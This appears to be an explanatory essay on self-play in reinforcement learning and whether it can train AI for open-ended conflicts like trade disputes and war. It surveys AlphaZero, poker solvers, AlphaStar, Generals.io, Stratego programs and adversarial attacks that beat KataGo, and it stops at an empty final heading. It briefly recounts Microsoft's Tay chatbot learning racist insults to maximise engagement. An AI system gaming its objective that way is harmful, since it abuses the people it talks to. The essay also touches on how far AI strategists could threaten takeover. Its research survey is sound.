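# Whether self-play can supply training data for open-ended strategic conflict

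## What self-play is and why its reach matters

Self-play is a method of training artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program plays a game against copies or past versions of itself and learns from the results. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a good score. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built a backgammon program that reached expert level through self-play.

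Self-play gained wide attention through the board game Go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, opens with March 15, 2016, the day DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished a match against the champion Lee Sedol with four wins to one. AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned by playing itself, without using any human games. It then won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated Lee.

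Self-play had replaced the human records as a source of data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was the method's appeal, because a way to build models from computing power alone is very interesting if data is the bottleneck.

### One cycle of self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, is the clearest example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and an estimate of the final result, written *v*.

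At the start of training, the network's parameters are random. Before its first move, the program simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried so far. The share of simulations that began with each move gives a second, better-informed set of probabilities, **π**, from which the program samples its move. It then does the same for the other side. When the game ends, the rules determine a score *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

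For each position in the game there is now a guess to compare with an outcome. The program adjusts its parameters *θ* to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the network's forecast approaches the game's actual result. The second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those from the search, and the third, weighted by a constant *c*, discourages large parameters. The adjusted network then plays the next games. Its searches start from better guesses, so those games provide better training data.

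This loop needs no human labelling, only computing time, because the search identifies promising moves and the rules determine the result. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second, on about 5,000 specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and once fully trained it lost none of 100 games against it. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three games, so the Go network learned nothing from the chess games.

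A copy is also a convenient opponent because it is always as strong as the learner. A novice who plays a master loses whatever he tries and learns little. Between equals, a small improvement changes who wins, and the opponent soon gains it too. Sutskever said of self-play that "you can never rest" in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).

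### The vocabulary of games

The terms for what such a program learns come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines most of them.

A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "raise with any pair, otherwise fold" in poker. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, such as the +1 AlphaZero receives for winning a game. In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in two-player poker, where every chip one player wins comes from the other. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. For example, a buyer and a seller want different prices, but both may prefer a sale to no sale.

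Games also differ in what the players can see. Go has *perfect information*, since both players see every stone and every past move. Poker has *hidden information*, since neither player sees the other's cards.

A *best response* is the policy that does best against the other players' fixed policies. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to play paper. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, two players are in equilibrium when both choose each gesture with equal probability.

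An equilibrium need not be a good result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard mixed-motive game, the police question two suspects separately. In Zhang and colleagues' version, if one confesses and the other lies, the one who confesses serves one year and the liar serves eight. If both confess, each serves seven years, and if both lie, each serves two. Confessing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so it is always the best response, and the only equilibrium is for both to confess. Two learning programs that settled on this equilibrium would each do worse than if both had lied. In two-player zero-sum games, however, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to limit the harm any opponent can do to it.

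### Closed games and open-ended conflict

Chess, Go and poker are *closed games*, contests with fixed, known rules, a list of legal moves and a computable result. A trade dispute or a war is an *open-ended conflict*, one whose players, possible actions and payoffs are not fixed or fully known beforehand. Closed games differ from open-ended conflicts in five ways, and AlphaZero's training cycle relied on all five.

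Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it needed to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. In a trade dispute, by contrast, the parties argue over what the treaty permits, and one may withdraw from it. AlphaZero also had a complete list of possible moves, 4,672 in its encoding of chess and 362 in Go (the 361 points of the board and a pass). A government under pressure has no such list, and the step that decides a conflict may be one nobody had thought of as a move.

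Third, the payoff for a win at chess is +1 by definition, whereas a government that ends a war may disagree with its own citizens about whether it won, and its aims may change during the war. A copy of the program is a fair stand-in for the opponent in a game where only the moves count. It is a less obvious stand-in for a cabinet, an insurgent group or an electorate, which can misread a signal, act from pride, or bring in an ally who was not in the contest at the start.

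Finally, self-play needs trials that are easy to repeat. It takes an enormous amount of trial and error, and Zhang and colleagues note that many of the trials would be impractical or unsafe outside a simulator. Developers therefore train in simulation and hope that the skill transfers to the real world.

The table compares six contests on these points. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their forces at the same time.

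| Contest | Rules | Legal actions | Payoffs | Opponents | Cheap repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Fixed | At most 362 a turn | Win or loss | One, in full view | Yes |
| Poker | Fixed | Fold, call or raise | Chips | One or more, with hidden cards | Yes |
| StarCraft II | Fixed by the software | Very many, all defined by the software | Win or loss | One in a duel, partly out of sight | Yes |
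| Diplomacy | Fixed for moves, open for talk | Listed orders, plus anything a player can say | Known scoring | Six, who bargain and break promises | Yes with programs, no with people |
| Trade dispute | Treaties and laws, open to challenge | No full list | Jobs, prices and votes, in disputed proportions | Governments, firms, voters | No |
| War | Few that bind | No full list | Disputed, and liable to change | States, armed groups, possible allies | No |

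Poker hides cards and StarCraft hides part of the map. This makes the games harder but not open-ended, because the rules still settle every move and result. Diplomacy is the first game in the table that is partly open-ended. Its moves are as well defined as those of chess, but much of the play consists of talk, and the value of a promise depends on the players.

### The doubts of 2018

Researchers saw the difficulty as soon as AlphaZero appeared. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that "games are a very, very unusual thing," and he was not sure that AlphaZero's ideas would carry over to other problems. As an example of a badly chosen goal, he cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft ran on Twitter for less than a day in 2016. Its goal was to engage people, and it learned that racist insults did this best.

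Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed to hidden information, which is part of most real strategic dealings and which he thought most of the field had neglected. He and Tuomas Sandholm had built a program that could handle it in one game, poker. The year before, their program, Libratus, had finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals in a 20-day contest. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, observed that every success so far had come in a setting that a computer could simulate perfectly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, stressed the difference between a true model of an environment and one that a machine has estimated, especially when the reality is complex. AI had not yet mastered StarCraft II at the time.

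Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, says that AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program, could beat the world's best StarCraft II players. Zhang and colleagues also list DeepNash, which ranked third among expert players on a site for Stratego (a board game with concealed pieces), and Cicero, which reached human level at Diplomacy by combining a language model with a policy trained through self-play. Another DeepMind program, MuZero, matched AlphaZero without being given the rules in advance. Researchers have also used self-play for a few physical tasks, such as robot football and drone volleyball, after considerable work to close the gap between the simulator and the real world.

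These results show that hidden information is not a general barrier, and they weaken the claim that a program must receive the rules in advance. They bear much less on Finn's point, because StarCraft and Stratego are still software with a score at the end, and volleyball obeys physics that engineers can write down. AlphaStar also began from expert human games. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concede in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents of this kind did not move from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards. They think that move is now close. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which pursues superintelligence through reinforcement learning and was valued by investors at $5 billion in April 2026.

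### Why the question matters

Sutskever also told Patel that self-play as developers used to practise it was "too narrow" because it builds only certain skills, which he listed as negotiation, conflict, some social skills and strategizing. A general-purpose assistant may have limited use for these skills, but they are close to what a strategist's job requires, so it matters a good deal whether they still work outside the games that produced them.

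Real conflicts provide very little to practise on. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 active state-based conflicts in 2025, the highest number since 1946, of which eight were international. In training, AlphaZero finished 65 games of chess about every twentieth of a second. The conflicts also differ from one another. The Russian invasion of Ukraine and the fighting in Sudan have different parties, weapons and aims, so lessons from one may mislead in the other. Nobody can replay a war from its first week with one decision changed, whereas AlphaZero's search ran 800 simulations of possible continuations before every training move.

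Researchers who study military AI describe the same scarcity. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) calls war "a rare and unpredictable event". *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) argues that as machine prediction becomes cheaper, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, and that war may supply too little of either. An AI that could learn strategy only from large amounts of practice would therefore need a substitute for real wars, such as simulated wars, games that resemble them, or the written record.

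Researchers disagree about how much this limits such a system. Silver and Sutton expect agents to generate their own data by acting in the world and learning from signals in it, such as profits, costs and error rates. They think that today's technology is a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms, and that such agents will find strategies "that might never occur to a human".

Sceptics argue that nobody can create realistic practice for open-ended conflict, and that this lack of practice limits how dangerous an AI could become as a strategist. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-term plans to justify the extra intelligence put into them.

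## Why self-play works in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can prepare for human opponents without ever meeting one. The reason is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. Every finite game of this kind has a number *v*, the *value* of the game. One player has a policy that earns at least *v* on average against any opponent, and the other has a policy that never concedes more than *v*. In symbols, if *A* is the table of payoffs to the first player, and *x* and *y* are the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions, then

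$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\, x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{x}\, x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; v$$

The two policies together form an equilibrium. If the game favours neither side, *v* is the payoff of a draw, so a player with an equilibrium policy will not lose on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, attribute the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go and poker to this fact. They add that self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

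### A worked example

Suppose one player picks a row while the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in the chosen cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

A row player who always picks Top or always picks Bottom loses 1 a round once the opponent notices. If the row player instead picks Top with probability *p*, the average payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 against Left and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against Right. The first amount rises with *p* and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest when they are equal. This happens at *p* = 2/5, where both are 0.2. By the same reasoning, a column player who picks Left with probability 2/5 loses at most 0.2 a round on average, so 0.2 is the value of the game.

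The row player could safely announce this policy in advance, because an opponent who knows the probabilities but not the next random draw still loses 0.2 a round on average. This is true whether the opponent is a champion, a beginner or a machine, so the row player needs no model of human behaviour.

An equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average payoff, but it does not exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses. If the column player always picks Left, for example, a row player who notices could switch to Top and earn 2 a round, ten times what the equilibrium policy earns.

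In a two-player zero-sum game, a copy of the learner can stand in for a human opponent during training because any move that hurts the learner improves the copy's score. Training therefore rewards the copy for finding the moves a human could use against the learner. The game may have several equilibria, but each guarantees a player the same value, so it does not matter which one training reaches.

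### Regret matching by hand

A few lines of algebra are enough to find the equilibrium of a small table. For larger games, programs approach an equilibrium through repeated play. One of the simplest methods is *regret matching*, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more the player would have earned by choosing it in every round so far. In each round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely.

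If both players use this method in the game above, each picks either action with probability 1/2 in the first round. We use average payoffs to remove the effect of luck. The row player earned 0.25 and would have earned 0.5 with Top and 0 with Bottom, so the regrets are +0.25 for Top and −0.25 for Bottom. The column player lost 0.25 and would have lost 0.5 with Left and nothing with Right.

So in the second round, the row player picks Top and the column player picks Right. The row player loses 1 but would have won 1 with Bottom, so the regret for Bottom rises by 2. In the third round, the regrets are 0.25 for Top and 1.75 for Bottom, so the row player picks Top with probability 0.25/2, or one in eight.

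| Round | Probability of Top | Probability of Left | Row player's regrets afterwards (Top, Bottom) | Column player's regrets afterwards (Left, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25, 1.75 | −3.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | −1.5, 2 | −1.875, 0.25 |

Both players keep overshooting. Only the average of each player's policies over all the rounds converges, and it does so unevenly. The row player's average probability of Top is 0.54 after three rounds, 0.40 after ten and 0.57 after fourteen.

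The error has an upper limit that shrinks as play continues. Because a player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, the new regrets sum to zero when weighted by the old positive ones. The sum of the squared positive regrets therefore grows each round by at most the sum of the squared new regrets, which is no more than 9 in this game. After *T* rounds, no regret exceeds 3√*T*, or 3/√*T* per round. Adding the two players' regrets gives a limit of 6/√*T* on how far either average policy can fall short of its guarantee. After fourteen rounds the limit is about 1.6, which is too loose to be useful. It falls to 0.06 after 10,000 rounds and 0.006 after a million, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

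A cruder learner that always switched to the best response to its opponent's latest policy might never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, two such learners would cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues call a game *non-transitive* if it contains cycles in which A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. Many of the techniques in later programs exist to keep self-play out of such cycles.

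### Why poker needs a different method from Go

AlphaZero instead looks for strong policies by repeating a cycle of search and retraining. This works well in chess and Go because nothing is hidden from the players. The program can therefore evaluate a position without considering what the players would have done in other positions, and in every position some single move is at least as good as any random mixture of moves.

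Neither is true of poker. Suppose the pot holds 2 chips and a player bets 2 more at the end of a hand. Calling means paying 2 for a chance to win 4, so the opponent breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can safely fold medium-strength hands, and the player's strong hands earn little. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent calls and the bluffs lose money. The value of betting with a weak hand depends on how often the same player bets with a strong one, and a search that starts from the weak hand alone ignores this dependence. Bakhtin and colleagues describe AlphaZero's form of search as unsound in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

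In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a method that suits such games. It applies regret matching throughout the game. The program groups together situations a player cannot tell apart, such as every deal in which she holds two queens and has seen the same bets, because she has to act the same way in all of them. It keeps separate regrets for each group and weights them by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player were trying to reach that point. This hypothetical is why the method is called "counterfactual". Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret for the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets in the groups. A program that reduces regret in every group therefore brings its average policy close to an equilibrium.

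Libratus, the poker program that beat four professionals in 2017, used a form of CFR to compute a strategy for a simplified version of two-player poker. During a hand, it then solved the current situation in finer detail. Two years later, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server.

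Von Neumann's theorem does not cover six-player poker, because with three or more players an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a fixed payoff. Bakhtin and colleagues still count it among the "highly adversarial" games in which self-play works. Players are not allowed to collude or make deals, and most hands soon come down to two people after the others fold, so a policy that treats everyone else as an enemy is nearly right. Self-play's success in poker does not show that it will work in games where players have more to gain by helping one another.

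### What AlphaStar added

StarCraft II posed two problems for plain self-play. The first was that a program has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so random play almost never leads to anything resembling a strategy. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using nearly a million recorded games. During the self-play that followed, the developers also penalised it for moving too far from the human style. Bakhtin and colleagues note that such penalties were usually meant to help programs learn from fewer games and to guide exploration, not to help them cooperate with human players.

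The second problem was that strategies can beat one another in a cycle. In StarCraft, an early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, the investor can outgrow a player who builds defences, and the defences can stop the early attack. A learner that plays only its latest copy may cycle through these strategies, forgetting how to beat the earlier ones. DeepMind addressed this by training a league of specialised opponents. *Main agents* trained against the whole league, and more often against opponents that beat them. *Main exploiters* trained to find flaws in the current main agents, and *league exploiters* looked for flaws shared across the league. DeepMind kept frozen copies of all three kinds as future opponents.

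AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of StarCraft II's public ranking, with a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. This does not quite prove that it was better than every human, and it was still unclear how much of the training setup was necessary.

### Generals.io without human data

A study of a simpler game, Generals.io, has since given a partial answer. Two players start from one square each on a grid of up to 23 by 23, build armies, and try to capture each other's base, called a general. They see only their own squares and the squares next to them, plus each side's total land and troops. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested whether a program could master this game by playing only its current self, with no reward except +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

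The previous attempt, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025), needed much more help. The researchers first trained a network to imitate strong human players, then improved it through self-play. Self-play produced the largest gain against humans, but it led to an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. The researchers then added a reward for gaining land, troops and castles relative to the opponent, and the new agent won 71.9 per cent of its games against the version without that reward. They also trained against a small population of different agents. The finished program ranked among the top 25 players.

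The 2026 agent was trained without human games, extra rewards or a population of agents. After seven days of training on four graphics processors (GPUs), it came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial on the game's public ladder. Straka and Schmid put the leaderboard at over 5,000 players in a workshop version of the paper. The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games in the trial. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, winning 189 games to 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time, and 32 to 18 against shimatetsu.

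The program learns by *policy gradient*. After a batch of games, it raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, with a cap on the size of each update. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) reports that Max Rudolph and colleagues, in more than 7,000 training runs, found that algorithms based on game theory did not clearly beat such general-purpose methods when information is hidden. Researchers had long assumed they would, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Straka suggests that the cap explains part of the method's success. A closely related algorithm, which penalises each new policy for departing from the last, provably converges to a type of equilibrium.

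Averaging also helped, as it does in regret matching. The researchers deployed a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, and from the 4,000th round onwards it beat the latest version at every checkpoint. Straka and colleagues suspect that the average retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer faces. The theory of regret does not cover this method, because averaging parameters is different from averaging policies.

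Straka and colleagues found a component of the agent's network that appears to track the enemy general while it is hidden, though no one had trained it to do so. After the two sides had met but before the general came into view, the component's strongest signal fell on the correct three-by-three block of squares 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing.

A faster simulator made the human data unnecessary. The old one produced about 3,500 turns a second, whereas the new one can exceed 40 million on a single GPU. Straka came to see the imitation and the extra rewards as workarounds for one underlying problem, a training loop that could not generate enough experience. The first agent learned from about 143 million samples, and the second trained on 260 billion timesteps. The second also had a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more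 experience. In a more controlled test, agents with the extra rewards led those without them by 150 points on the Elo rating scale after 24 hours of training but by only 90 after 48, which fits his explanation.

Training still relied on some human help. A random player almost never finds a general 17 or more steps away, so the researchers started training with the two generals only two to six squares apart and widened the gap in stages. They also chose by hand which facts about the past the network should remember. Generals.io is also a much smaller game than StarCraft, with fewer than 5,000 possible orders a turn. The result shows that hidden information and long games, about 730 turns on average here, are not enough to make replays or a league necessary. But given the human help and the smaller game, it does not show that AlphaStar could have done without either.

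First place also falls short of the minimax guarantee. Mithraaaa still won about a quarter of his games against the agent, and by the time Straka finished his account, it had slipped to second on the ladder as others built on the published code. A trained network only approximates an equilibrium, and opponents can exploit its weaknesses, as researchers have done even with superhuman Go programs.

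### The latest result in Stratego

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the rank of an enemy piece only when one of their own pieces fights it. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible game states. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that reached the level of human experts. DeepNash did not use search, because no existing search technique could handle the number of possible hidden arrangements. It relied instead on self-play designed to approach an equilibrium.

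A newer program, Ataraxos, has brought search back. A second network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. The program generates plausible arrangements, simulates its candidate moves against them and picks a move based on the results. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to one with four draws, after 163 million games against itself. That was about a thirty-fourth of the number DeepNash had played, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). To prevent cycles, Ataraxos's developers let its policy change a lot early in training and progressively less later. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost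 at a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier efforts.

The approach works in more than one game. InternetUA reports that the same design beat three world champions at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program that achieved superhuman play in Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In two-player games with fixed rules, hidden information is now an engineering problem that can be solved on a fairly modest budget.

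### The conditions these successes share

All of these programs practised in an exact simulator. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 ranked games, and it matched the real game on every square at every turn. Accuracy matters because self-play finds strategies that win in the simulator, including any that win only because the simulator is wrong.

These games also had a result that a computer could work out. Even when nobody disputes who won, small changes in how that result is scored can alter what a program learns. Straka gives the example of making a reward worth slightly less the later it arrives, a common setting in reinforcement learning. A losing agent then stalls to postpone its −1 when it should gamble on a comeback, and a winning agent takes needless risks to collect its +1 sooner.

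The third condition is a very large number of games. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games of chess, and Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent each played more than a hundred million games. Human records and hand-designed rewards can replace some of this practice, as they did for AlphaStar and the first Generals.io agent, but both programs still improved mostly in simulation.

Finally, the players' interests were strictly opposed, or nearly so in six-player poker. This makes it safe to train without humans, because a policy that withstands the worst an opponent can do also withstands what people do. Where players can gain by cooperating, a program also has to know what its partners expect of it, and playing with copies of itself may teach it conventions quite different from the ones people use.

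## Weaknesses that remain in superhuman Go programs

A program can beat nearly everyone and still lose badly to an opponent who has prepared for it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock does well against people who favour scissors, but loses every round to someone who always picks paper. Average strength therefore depends on the opponents, while *exploitability* measures how much more than the value of the game a best response to the policy would earn, regardless of which opponents the program has faced. The minimax guarantee amounts to zero exploitability, and it holds only for an exact equilibrium, which practical training approaches but does not reach.

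Ladder rankings, Elo ratings and matches against champions all measure average strength. For example, the training site for KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019, rates each new network by its results against other KataGo networks. The site warns that this may inflate the ratings slightly. KataGo learns through self-play in the style of AlphaZero, and volunteers' computers have contributed more than 95 million games to its current training run.

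Exploitability is harder to measure. In a small game, a computer can work out the best response exactly, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for this. Researchers instead train an attacker against the program and count how often the attacker wins, which gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

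Wang and colleagues also changed the search. AlphaZero uses its own network to simulate its opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The attacker's search used the attacker's network for its own moves and KataGo's network for the replies. The attacker started from random parameters and would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early versions, moved on to later ones as its win rate rose, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

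Wang and colleagues first found that KataGo could be lured into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer Go scoring rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The attacker got KataGo to pass before removing those stones, and won 99.9 per cent of games against a version that did not search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

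The researchers repeated the training against this patched version of KataGo, and a different attack emerged. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

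This *cyclic attack* won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero and the attacker's average payoff is about 0.95. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

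More search helped KataGo only a little. Even when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games to the attacker. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it otherwise plays so poorly that human amateurs beat it. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become less common among highly skilled players of games like Go.

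### Transfer to other programs and to people

The attacker was trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. In these games, its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

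People adapted the idea much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

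### Why self-play left the gap

Self-play is poor at exposing errors that both copies of the network share. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the copy playing the other side rates it as safe too and rarely tries to capture it. The training data therefore contains little evidence that the rating was wrong.

The arithmetic of training makes this worse. A network learns by reducing its average error over the positions in its training data, which we can write as

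$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s} d(s)\,\ell_{\theta}(s)$$

where *d*(*s*) is the share of the data made up of position *s* and *ℓ*(*s*) is the network's error there. In self-play, the program's own choices determine *d*. A position that neither copy would create has a share close to zero, so even a gross error there adds almost nothing to the total. An attacker is free to steer every game into such positions.

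In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the error might come from a naive method the network learned for counting a group's liberties (the empty points next to it) and its eyes (the empty points it encloses, two of which normally make it safe from capture). The method works on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games. Even where it should fail, the group often survives, so the network is under little pressure to learn a harder method that handles rings.

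A later experiment suggests that training on human games can produce this blind spot too. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players. One was a convolutional network, the type KataGo used, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat this network 70 per cent of the time. Rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples seems a better explanation than self-play alone.

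### Three attempts at a defence

Adding examples of the cyclic attack to KataGo's training did not remove the weakness, which suggests that missing examples were not the whole problem. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won fewer than one game in 50, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks. It won 47 per cent of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

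In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later KataGo networks, and also tested two other defences. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can directly influence how the network processes every other point. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

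| Defended program | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
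| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as input. More search largely prevents this blunder but is less effective against the cyclic attacks.

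The nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to exploit but lowered its average strength. The separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The original KataGo network beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games when each examined 4,096 positions.

The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness, but a larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs only briefly, which is why the attacker's training compute exceeds 100 per cent of the program's own, and the program needed a great deal of search to reach the level of top humans. Ju and colleagues found that a network combining the two designs lost only 24 per cent of its games from the ring openings, compared with 70 per cent for the convolutional network. However, they did not train a new attacker against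 it, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested had also looked good against the old attacker.

Tseng and colleagues point to two problems. First, defences do not generalise. The cyclic attacks differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but a human can answer all of them by capturing the inner group. The networks instead seem to learn the variants one at a time. Second, training lacks variety. A learner that always faces an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may stop exploring and settle on a flawed way of judging groups. The evidence for the first explanation is more direct, because the failures continued after the networks had trained on many examples of rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing the second with methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or with the equilibrium-seeking method behind DeepNash, the Stratego program.

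### The position in 2026

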